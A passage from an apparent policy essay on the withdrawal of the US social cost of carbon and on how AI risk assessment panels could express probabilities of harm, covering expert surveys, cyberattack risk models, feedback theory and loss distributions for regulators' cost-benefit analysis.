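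On 5 May, Clark (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* that they would need to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Jeffrey Clark was then acting head of the OMB office that reviews regulations. He had also been one of the manufacturers' lawyers in *Zero Zone*, as the Seventh Circuit's list of counsel shows.

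Under the White House guidance, an agency must first check whether the law requires it to consider emissions. If not, it should remove them from its own rules and guidance. If so, it should do the minimum the law requires and normally count only effects in the United States. Where the courts require an agency to quantify emissions, it may report tons but should not convert them to dollars. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that the guidance revoked the EPA's value of $190 a ton.

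Clark reasoned that officials would rely too heavily on very uncertain dollar figures when weighing them against more concrete costs and benefits. He listed eight sources of uncertainty, including future population, economic growth, technology and the discount rate. Climate sensitivity is not on the list by name, and the closest item is whether, and how much, human emissions are changing the climate, a far more basic doubt than whether ECS is 2 or 4 °C.

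NHTSA made a similar argument in the Ninth Circuit and lost. Clark wrote that he knew of no Supreme Court ruling requiring agencies to put a dollar value on emissions. He added that if an appeals court did require it, agencies should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow an appeals court's reading of the law in later cases. He was right that the Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind every agency under every law. But that ruling faulted NHTSA for failing to put a dollar value on CO2, so a figure in tons would not answer the same objection.

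Michael Greenstone, who helped create the federal SCC, said the policy replaced facts with feelings, according to Friedman in the *New York Times*. A similar dispute had begun in January over the paper by Frei and colleagues at the Heritage Foundation, which found the GIVE model very sensitive to its assumptions. Resources' *When Put to the Test, Higher Social Cost of Carbon Stands Firm*, published by the institute that helped develop GIVE, objects that the Heritage paper uses this uncertainty to justify a value of exactly zero. The objection is fair, because a wide range of mostly positive estimates does not support a value at or below its lower end.

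### The repeals of 2026

In January 2026 President Trump withdrew the United States from the IPCC. US agencies can still use the IPCC's published ranges and the public FaIR calibration. The National Academies had suggested that US officials tell the IPCC which climate measures they needed for the SCC, but the withdrawal makes that much harder.

A month later, on 12 February, the president announced the repeal of the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, according to Fair Observer. The finding had concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and the EPA had used it as a legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles and industry. In its proposal to repeal the finding, the administration had cited a Department of Energy climate report (2025), which calls SCC estimates "highly uncertain" and "not intrinsically informative" about the effects of climate change on the economy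 or society.

In September the EPA repealed its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. It also proposed to find that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over those plants' greenhouse gases, according to *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, 2026). Hankins, Doniger and Levin work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which is suing over the repeal, and they accuse the agency of hiding the repeal's full impact. *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher, 2026) reports that in late October the administration announced it would also rescind a 2024 rule on methane leaks from oil and gas production.

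Clark's guidance covers the analyses behind all these repeals. An agency that follows it shows the savings to industry in dollars and the extra emissions, at most, in tons. Here is what that does to an invented repeal that saves companies $1 billion a year and adds 20 million tons of CO2:

| Value per ton | Added climate damage | Result in the total |
|---|---|---|
| $190 | $3.8 billion | loss of $2.8 billion |
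| $51 | $1.02 billion | loss of $20 million |
| $7 | $140 million | gain of $860 million |
| $1 | $20 million | gain of $980 million |
| None | not counted | gain of $1 billion |

The last two rows are almost the same because the lowest value from 2017 had already removed nearly all the climate damage from the total, though an agency that used it could still tell a court that its value was not zero. If the courts uphold the EPA's new claim about its authority, the choice of value will matter even less, because the agency will have no power plant limits to analyse.

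### The argument about false precision

The EPA used uncertainty in a similar way for ordinary air pollution in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles. In a rule on gas turbines, it argued that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" and more confidence than the science supported (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*). The agency said it would keep quantifying emissions but would not return to dollar values until it trusted its models enough.

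Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, replied that the agency could express its uncertainty by publishing a range, as it had done before. The turbine rule itself contains such a range. According to Mondaq, the EPA estimated that the rule would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by between 15 and 296 tons in 2032, a difference of about 20 times.

Mondaq's main point is that the change did not affect the legal test for the turbine standards. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base these standards on the best proven technology, taking cost into account, and a federal appeals court held in 1973 that the EPA can do this without a full cost-benefit analysis. The dollar values matter more for White House review and public debate, where the total often gets the most attention.

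The EPA does have a point about how people read these numbers. News reports usually gave only $51 or, later, $190, even though the Working Group always published four SCC values and in 2016 added a chart of the ranges.

Even a very wide range can be enough to settle some decisions. Rennert and colleagues' 5th to 95th percentile range for the SCC runs from $44 to $413 a ton. A measure that costs $20 a ton is worth adopting anywhere in that range, and one that costs $500 a ton is not worth adopting for its climate benefits alone. Officials have to decide how much weight to give each part of the range only when a measure's cost falls within it, as $100 a ton does. If the agency publishes no dollar value, officials can't use its analysis to tell these three cases apart.

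## What AI assessment panels publish and what a regulator would need

Two international bodies now assess the evidence on AI for governments, somewhat as the IPCC does for climate change. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*. The other, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive one for 2027. Both warn of severe harm, but mostly without giving numerical probabilities. The Working Group had more precise information in 2010, because the IPCC had at least defined "likely" numerically.

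### Who writes the two assessments

Governments asked for the Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The newest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots that also write software. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is the chair. According to the report, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, is not among the 29.

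Advisers, companies and campaign groups comment on drafts, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025 and focuses on "emerging risks", those that come with the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action", so a regulator can't infer anything about a risk's probability from its inclusion.

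The UN General Assembly created the other body in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The members describe the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) as "a broad consensus among its members", though no member had to endorse every point. At the launch briefing, transcribed by the United Nations, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half and called its content "the minimum we all agree on".

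That rule makes the findings hard to dismiss, but it hides the upper tail. Suppose the members' estimates of the chance of some disaster run from 0.1 to 20 percent. All 40 can agree that the chance is at least 0.1 percent, but the average of their estimates could be 5 percent. A cost-benefit analysis would need a figure closer to the average.

The two assessments also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN panel. The panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

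Neither body recommends policies. An AFP reporter asked at the briefing whether this repeated an early mistake of the IPCC, which in her view had described the science but had no effect. Bengio replied that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. The UN has a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do.

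### How they express uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that the largest training runs have "likely exceeded" 10^26 calculations. The first claim is a forecast about whole economies, and the second is an estimate of something that has already happened. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" would mean a probability above 66 percent in both. The Safety Report includes no such scale in its introduction or its account of how the authors worked, and the UN panel's preliminary report has none either.

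For the future of AI, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the OECD and call all of them "plausible":

| Progress by 2030 | What AI systems can do | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | Work as useful assistants | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
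| Continues | Complete many professional tasks that take people a month | Computing power on chips |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive work | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD's four scenarios have no probabilities. The Working Group also lacked probabilities for its five economic scenarios, and it weighted them equally. An agency that weighted the OECD's scenarios equally would be assuming a 25 percent chance that AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work by 2030.

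Bengio said at the launch that governments should choose policies that hold up in every plausible scenario. This is sensible when such a policy exists. But if a safeguard is worth its cost only when progress accelerates, officials have to decide how likely acceleration is.

The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio went slightly further in the press release from the United Nations (2026), saying that "science currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm".

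Bengio's statement is true whether the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 2 or 1 in a million. It resembles the IPCC's remark that high climate sensitivities "still cannot be excluded", but it comes without the kind of range and central value that the Working Group used to fit its distribution.

The panel does publish probabilistic forecasts about productivity in the United States, drawn from a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters. The United Nations gives the economists' median estimate of AI's contribution as about 1.2 percentage points of growth a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 if AI advances rapidly. So the panel has no general objection to reporting expert opinion as numbers, but for biological and chemical attacks by private groups it writes only that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood".

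### Why experts disagree

The Safety Report has described disagreement about severe risks in much the same way since its first version. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of large-scale harm, including loss of control over AI, "debated among researchers". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others expected severe dangers within a few years. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the newest edition notes that views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely.

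The 2024 version also explained that experts often differ because they have different expectations about how society will respond and how fast AI will advance.

This matters a great deal to a regulator. Imagine two experts who agree that some disaster has a 10 percent chance without safeguards and a 1 percent chance with them. One is 90 percent sure that governments will adopt the safeguards, and the other thinks the chance is only 20 percent:

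Optimist: 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 10 percent = 1.9 percent

Pessimist: 0.2 × 1 percent + 0.8 × 10 percent = 8.2 percent

Two experts could give survey answers about the overall risk that differ by a factor of four, yet agree that the safeguards lower it by 9 percentage points. A regulator needs to know the effect of the safeguards, which a question about the overall risk doesn't reveal.

Agreeing on the speed of AI progress may not settle much either. The report from Bengio's panel includes a productivity survey in which most of the disagreement among experts remained when they all considered the same scenario for AI progress. That result seems to conflict with Bengio's comment to reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different pictures of where AI is heading.

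### Who would use a probability

In the United States, an agency that wanted to require safety tests for AI models would normally have to show that the benefits justify the costs, because Executive Order 12866 covers significant rules on any subject. The cost of the tests is fairly easy to estimate. The benefit is the harm they prevent, which depends on how likely the harm is with and without them. For rules that affect the economy by more than $1 billion a year, Circular A-4 also calls for a formal uncertainty analysis.

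The European Commission also assesses the effects of its major proposals. For the AI Act, it estimated in 2021 that making a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 comply with the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. It described the benefits for safety and fundamental rights largely in words. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so European officials also need some view of the probability, even if they never convert the risk to euros.

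An EU assessment can compare effects that have a monetary value with effects described only in words. The US procedure also allows this, but its total omits any benefit without a dollar value, as it did with reductions in CO2 before 2008.

### One published valuation

Stanford economist Charles Jones put a value on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of a disaster that could kill everyone, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. US agencies already use this measure for road safety and pollution. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

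Jones applies it to a 1 percent risk of death from AI:

$10 million × 0.01 = $100,000 per person

US output is about $86,000 per person a year, so by this measure people would give up more than a year's output to remove the risk. The payment is $5,000 a year if spread over 20 years, or about 6 percent of output.

The value is proportional to the probability. A 0.1 percent risk gives a value of $10,000 per person, and a 10 percent risk gives $1 million. Few people could pay $1 million, so the shortcut only works for small risks. Jones also built a fuller model that allows for limited budgets and for spending that only partly works. It supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year under a wide range of assumptions, even without counting any benefit to future generations.

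He also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The comparison makes large spending on AI safety seem less strange, though it assumes the Covid response was worth its cost.

A regulator with no probability could turn the calculation around, in what Circular A-4 calls a break-even analysis. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion in total:

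$10 billion / $3,400 trillion = about 1 in 340,000

The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by at least 1 in 340,000. This test is too easy to pass, because almost any rule meets it if someone claims that the rule slightly lowers the risk of extinction, much as in Nordhaus's asteroid example. No survey or model can distinguish a reduction of 1 in 340,000 from no reduction or a small increase.

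The harder question is whether the rule works. The UN panel counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can lock in measures that don't help. A rule with no effect is worth nothing in Jones's formula, however high the risk. A full analysis would also subtract any benefits the rule delays, such as new medicines.

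### Surveys and forecasting panels

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 forecasting tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a good record of predicting events over months or a few years.

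The last column below applies Jones's shortcut to a policy that removes a tenth of the risk:

| Who answered | Outcome | Median probability | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 percent | $50,000 |
| AI researchers | The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10 percent | $100,000 |
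| AI specialists in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3 percent | $30,000 |
| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent | $3,800 |

The values are only illustrative, because disempowerment is not death and many people alive today will have died of other causes by 2100. They still show that the estimate depends heavily on whom the government asks. The specialists' figure is eight times the superforecasters', and months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

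The first two rows have a different problem. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so its probability can't be higher than that of all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate for loss of control is twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap, but the wording probably matters too. About 15 percent of the researchers invited to the survey took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

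Forecasts of AI progress are easier to test than forecasts of extinction, which nobody can yet check. Bengio and colleagues report a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament. Experts in the study gave a 50 percent chance that AI would solve 75 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. According to the United Nations, the best score had already reached 88 percent in 2026, on a set that includes much harder problems. This miss is a reason to be careful with the experts' estimates of how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive, although one miss doesn't discredit them.

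The institute also asked how likely AI progress was to speed up so much that advances like those from 2018 to 2024 would take two years instead of six. The median answer was 20 percent among AI experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. These are the most specific probabilities Bengio and colleagues give for a sudden acceleration, but someone would still have to estimate how much harm the faster progress would cause.

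### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Another way to get a number is to break a risk into parts that are easier to estimate. Cyberattacks suit this method because they happen often and leave records. Here is an invented example for attacks on hospitals:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2 percent | 3 percent |
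| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $200 million | $450 million |

AI adds $250 million a year in this example. A rule that prevents half of that increase is worth $125 million a year, and an agency can compare that directly with the rule's cost.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Malcolm Murray also leads a chapter of the 2026 Safety Report. The researchers divided each type of attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They asked experts how an AI system with a given score on cybersecurity tests would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. The experts answered separately, then saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. The team also had language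 models act as experts. It combined the estimates by drawing thousands of random values, as the Working Group did with climate sensitivity.

They found that AI generally made attacks more effective, but the size of the effect is uncertain because errors in the four factors multiply. If each factor could be half or double its best estimate, the highest possible result is 256 times the lowest. Errors in different factors often partly cancel, so the likely range is narrower, unless the same experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about all four.

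The link between test scores and real attacks is probably the weakest part. The UN panel reports that the best score on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce known software flaws, rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year. This large improvement may not lead to a similar increase in harm, because hospitals also have backups and security staff, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world effects the "evaluation gap".

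Researchers can compare a cyberattack model with the losses that companies and insurers record each year, and correct it when it is wrong. Loss of control over AI has no record of past disasters, so a similar model of that risk would depend on expert judgement at nearly every step, and even for the list of steps.

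## Which steps an AI panel could repeat

The Working Group could turn the IPCC's range into a dollar value because scientists had already agreed on a quantity to estimate and had several kinds of evidence about it. A theory also suggested the shape of its probability curve, economists had built models of the damage, and agencies needed the result. Researchers have rough versions of most of these for AI-assisted cyberattacks, but almost none for a loss of control over AI.

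### A shared quantity

People who study clouds, volcanoes or ice ages can all estimate ECS, and their results are comparable because they all estimate the warming from a doubling of CO2. AI risk has no such shared quantity. According to *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), the threshold for an AI catastrophe could be 10,000 deaths or 100,000, or damage of hundreds of millions or hundreds of billions of dollars. Estimates of "P(doom)", a popular term for the chance of an existential disaster from AI, are also hard to compare, because some people mean human extinction while others include permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom).

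A panel could choose a narrower quantity, such as the annual losses from one kind of attack. Before the UN panel existed, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that the panel agree on a definition of risk and possible thresholds. This is probably the easiest gap to fill because it requires agreement but no new evidence.

A measure of AI capability is another candidate. Like ECS, it would describe the source of the harm instead of the harm itself. But an ECS of 3 °C means the same thing in any decade, whereas researchers have to replace capability tests as AI systems become too capable for them.

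### Independent lines of evidence

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence about AI risk: capability tests, structured surveys of experts, reports of past incidents, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These are not fully independent. For example, the nine cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) rely on experts to estimate what a given test score means for real attacks, so risk estimates based on the test results are only as reliable as the experts' judgement.

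Experts are also scarce. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists and nine agreed to take part, but they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five experts. In the ransomware scenario, the specialists' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Records of past attacks are also incomplete, because attackers publish little and victims often don't disclose them.

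Controlled trials could supply separate evidence. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. But a trial like this only tests the models available when it is run, whereas a temperature reading from 1900 is still evidence about ECS.

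Even this kind of trial is hard to design for a loss of control. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that the first estimates for unprecedented risks will have to rely heavily on expert opinion.

### A theory of feedbacks

The closest AI counterpart to Roe and Baker's feedback formula comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They model how AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on. Progress in algorithms feeds back on itself in two ways. Earlier discoveries make further ones easier or harder, and better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find new algorithms. In simplified form:

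total feedback = direct effect of past discoveries + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. If the total is below 1, growth slows unless people add more researchers or computing power. If the total is above 1, growth accelerates by itself.

Suppose algorithms start out improving at a rate of 100 percent a year and nothing else changes. The starting rate and the feedback values are invented:

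| Total feedback | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms after four years, compared with the start | 19 times | 55 times | 3,125 times |

As with ECS, errors of the same size move the result much further up than down, so a forecast of AI capability should probably have a long upper tail.

The theory doesn't yet determine how long the tail is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent and think it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the paper's economists call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid acceleration.

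The feedback could also weaken as research runs short of people, data or computing power, so a total above 1 may not last. Zaliapin and Ghil made this objection to a constant feedback factor. It is stronger here, because Roe and Baker could at least cite a dozen model experiments in which the change was small. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. Even with those figures, the theory would describe AI's capability but not the harm that might result.

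### From capability to damage

DICE and PAGE were almost twenty years old when the Working Group used them, but AI damage models are much newer. The cyberattack models fit a curve to the experts' answers about each part of the risk, using a method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

The choice of curve matters here as well. For quantities such as damage per attack, Murray and colleagues use a curve with a lowest value, a most likely value and a highest value. Its mean is:

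mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With invented values of $1 million (lowest), $5 million (most likely) and $50 million (highest), the mean is about $12 million. Changing only the highest value to $500 million raises the mean to about $87 million. The upper limit works like the 10 °C cut-off for ECS, except that the researchers derive it from each expert's stated confidence range. Murray and colleagues warn that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, which experts find hard to estimate by intuition, and suggest modelling it separately. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

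### An agency that needs the result

US agencies would have to justify an AI rule under the same executive order that led to the SCC, but they could not share one value across many rules. A ton of CO2 does the same harm whether it comes from a truck or from a power plant supplying electricity to a shop refrigerator, so agencies used a single price per ton in almost a hundred regulations. AI risk has no equivalent unit, because a rule on safety testing and a rule on protecting AI systems from theft reduce different risks by different amounts. Each agency would need its own estimate of the reduction.

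The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon also designed the SCC for rules that barely change total emissions. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a single rule covering all of them could greatly change the total risk.

European regulators may have less use for an average expressed in money. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the European Commission's view that whether a precaution is proportionate "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". They could instead use the probability that harm exceeds a set level within a set period, one of the outputs that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* proposes.

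### An invented range for AI losses

Suppose a panel says that annual losses from some AI-enabled harm have a median of $10 billion, a two-thirds chance of falling between $2 billion and $50 billion, and equal chances of falling below or above that range. The numbers are invented, but the statement is clearer than AR4's statement on ECS, which did not specify the exact probability of its range, what its central value meant, or how the remaining probability was split between the two sides.

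Both ends of the range differ from the median by a factor of 5, so fitting a log-normal curve works as it did for ECS:

standard deviation of the logarithm = ln 5 / 0.967 = 1.66

mean = $10 billion × exp(1.66² / 2) = about $40 billion

The log-logistic curve, another standard choice, has a similar shape but a fatter tail. With x in billions of dollars, it is:

P(loss > x) = 10 / (10 + x)

This gives five-sixths at $2 billion, one half at $10 billion and one-sixth at $50 billion, exactly as the panel said. But the two curves have very different averages:

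| | Log-normal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of $2 billion to $50 billion | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Median | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 95th percentile | $154 billion | $190 billion |
| 99th percentile | $480 billion | $990 billion |
| Mean, if no loss can exceed $1 trillion | $37 billion | $46 billion |
| Mean, if no loss can exceed $100 trillion | $40 billion | $92 billion |
| Mean, with no limit | $40 billion | infinite |

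The rows with a limit count any larger loss as equal to the limit. In the log-logistic tail, doubling the loss roughly halves the chance of exceeding it. Losses of $1 trillion to $2 trillion therefore add about as much to the mean as losses of $2 trillion to $4 trillion, and the same holds for each further doubling.

Suppose a rule costs $3 billion a year and prevents a tenth of the losses. Its benefit is $1 billion a year if an official uses the median loss, $4 billion with the log-normal mean, and $9.2 billion with the log-logistic mean when losses are capped at $100 trillion. The official's choice therefore decides whether the rule passes, and the panel's statement is consistent with all three. It would also take a long record of losses to tell which curve fits better. If the curves describe how losses vary from year to year, a loss above $500 billion happens about once in 106 years under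 the log-normal curve and once in 51 years under the log-logistic curve.

The log-normal mean of $40 billion is higher than three-quarters of the possible outcomes. Murray and colleagues found the same pattern in their human experts' estimates for ransomware. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when the inputs could be wrong by several factors of ten. That is true for anyone who wants to know the typical outcome, but a regulator comparing total costs with total benefits still needs the mean.

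### Publishing words alone

A panel could describe the risks in words and give no numbers, as the existing AI assessments mostly do. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best argument for this. They argue that people give a number more credit than a description, even when the number is a guess. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases or a reliable theory, and extinction from AI has neither. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialist at the 75th percentile gave a 12 percent chance of extinction from AI, at least 100 times the figure from the superforecaster at the 25th percentile. A government that restricts people's freedom on the basis of such a number has to be able to explain it to them.

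The climate case provides the best argument against stating likelihoods in words alone. In 2010 the physicist Robert Socolow, who advised US policymakers, wanted to tell them how likely a very high ECS was. AR4 gave a "likely" range of 2 to 4.5 °C. He took "likely" to mean 66 percent and split the remaining 34 percent evenly between values above and below the range, which gave a 17 percent chance of more than 4.5 °C. The report said only that such values "cannot be excluded". *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements* (Socolow 2011) compares that wording to a stock prospectus describing risks the company doesn't take seriously, whereas 17 percent is the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette.

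When Socolow asked what had happened, he received an unpublished chart that Martin Manning, one of the leaders of AR4's physical science volume, had made to help the authors' discussions. It labeled the region above 4.5 °C both "17%" and "cannot be excluded". Some authors had thought such values very unlikely, and others that nobody could determine the probability. The published phrase hid this disagreement. Socolow then looked at eleven published curves, similar to those in AR4. Five put the chance of more than 4.5 °C at 3 to 9 percent, four put it at 22 to 28 percent, and the other two gave 14 and 48 percent.

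Readers can also misjudge the words used to express probability. The review *Financial climate risk* (2024) cites a study suggesting that people may take many of the IPCC's probability terms to mean less than intended. Stating findings in words also doesn't keep numbers out of regulation, since the Working Group supplied its own numbers.

### Stating the tail

Socolow asked the IPCC to describe the worst outcomes vividly in its next report and to publish the disagreements that remained among the authors. For example, they could have written that some of them put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C at 17 percent and others at 5 percent, and explained why. He also wanted "likely" ranges to contain exactly 66 percent of the probability, with the rest split equally above and below the range unless the authors said otherwise.

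These rules would have removed several of the choices the Working Group had to make, and an AI panel could adopt them with little effort. But the invented range for AI losses already follows the rules on ranges and still doesn't determine the mean loss. The panel should therefore also state both the chance of an extreme loss and the average size of such a loss. The chance alone isn't enough, because a 1 percent chance of losses above $500 billion adds $10 billion to the mean if those losses average $1 trillion, but $100 billion if they average $10 trillion.

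One objection is that nobody can check such small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. An expert who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to publish forecasts of progress, but it doesn't answer the objection about rare disasters.

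The need for agreement is another obstacle. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), IPCC reports often focus on expected outcomes with numerical estimates because authors can reach consensus on those. A panel that publishes only what all its members accept may produce good estimates for the middle of the range and none for the tail. Morse and colleagues propose a norm of including every credible position, which is close to what Socolow wanted.

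### Scenarios for agencies to sample

The EPA's climate emulator came with 2,237 complete sets of values, and the agency drew from them at random. An AI panel could publish similar sets, each with values for the speed of AI progress, the number of attacks, the strength of defences and the damage.

The advantage is that related values stay together. Suppose there are either 100 or 300 successful attacks a year, each doing either $10 million or $50 million of damage, with even odds in each case. If the number of attacks and the damage per attack are unrelated, the average annual loss is $6 billion. If the same advances in AI raise both, it is $8 billion. If more attacks mean less damage from each, because criminals turn to smaller victims, it is $4 billion. Two agencies that sampled from separate ranges could easily miss this relationship.

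Carpenter and colleagues suggest how to write scenarios for disasters that have never happened. One team would describe possible catastrophes in detail, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the probability and cost of each. A US government programme set a precedent for part of this in 2024, when it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta.

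The insurers in that exercise were told to assume the bomb had gone off, so they never had to say how likely it was. An AI panel would have to give its scenarios probabilities, or users would probably weight them equally, as the Working Group did with its economic scenarios. Climate scientists could at least look for sets of values that agreed with past temperatures and other observations. An AI panel has no record of AI catastrophes it could use to rule out bad scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues also stress that some disasters will be ones nobody has imagined, and repeated rounds of writing can reduce their number but not eliminate them.

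### Leaving out probabilities

Under the last policy, the panel describes how harm could occur and which safeguards might prevent it, and agencies calculate how large the risk must be for a rule's benefits to cover its cost. In the example above, a $3 billion rule that prevents a tenth of the losses breaks even if average losses are $30 billion a year. Officials can then focus on whether average losses would reach that level, and nobody has to invent a probability.

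The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for acting when no one can assign probabilities. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the principle would justify regulating AI to avoid the worst outcome even without conclusive evidence that it will happen. Sunstein also wants governments to choose the cheapest ways of reducing a risk.

The weakness is that somebody still has to decide whether average losses exceed $30 billion, and the agency usually knows less about this than the panel and may have a stake in the answer. For extinction, the threshold is so low that almost any rule passes, so the calculation doesn't help officials choose between rules.

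The right policy therefore depends on the harm. For attacks that happen every year, ranges with a described tail seem best, because the panel can correct them using each year's losses. Shared scenarios are worth the extra work when several causes are correlated. For extinction or a permanent loss of control, it is more honest to publish a break-even calculation than a single probability, if the panel also publishes its members' disagreements and their reasons. Describing a harm only in words is hard to defend when agencies will have to weigh that harm against costs.

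### Human choices

Unlike ECS, the chance of an AI disaster depends on what governments do. A warning could lead to safeguards that prevent the disaster, which would make the forecast look wrong. Attackers adapt too. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to steal data and lock its victims' files but now increasingly just steals the data. Murray and colleagues' models leave out new defences.

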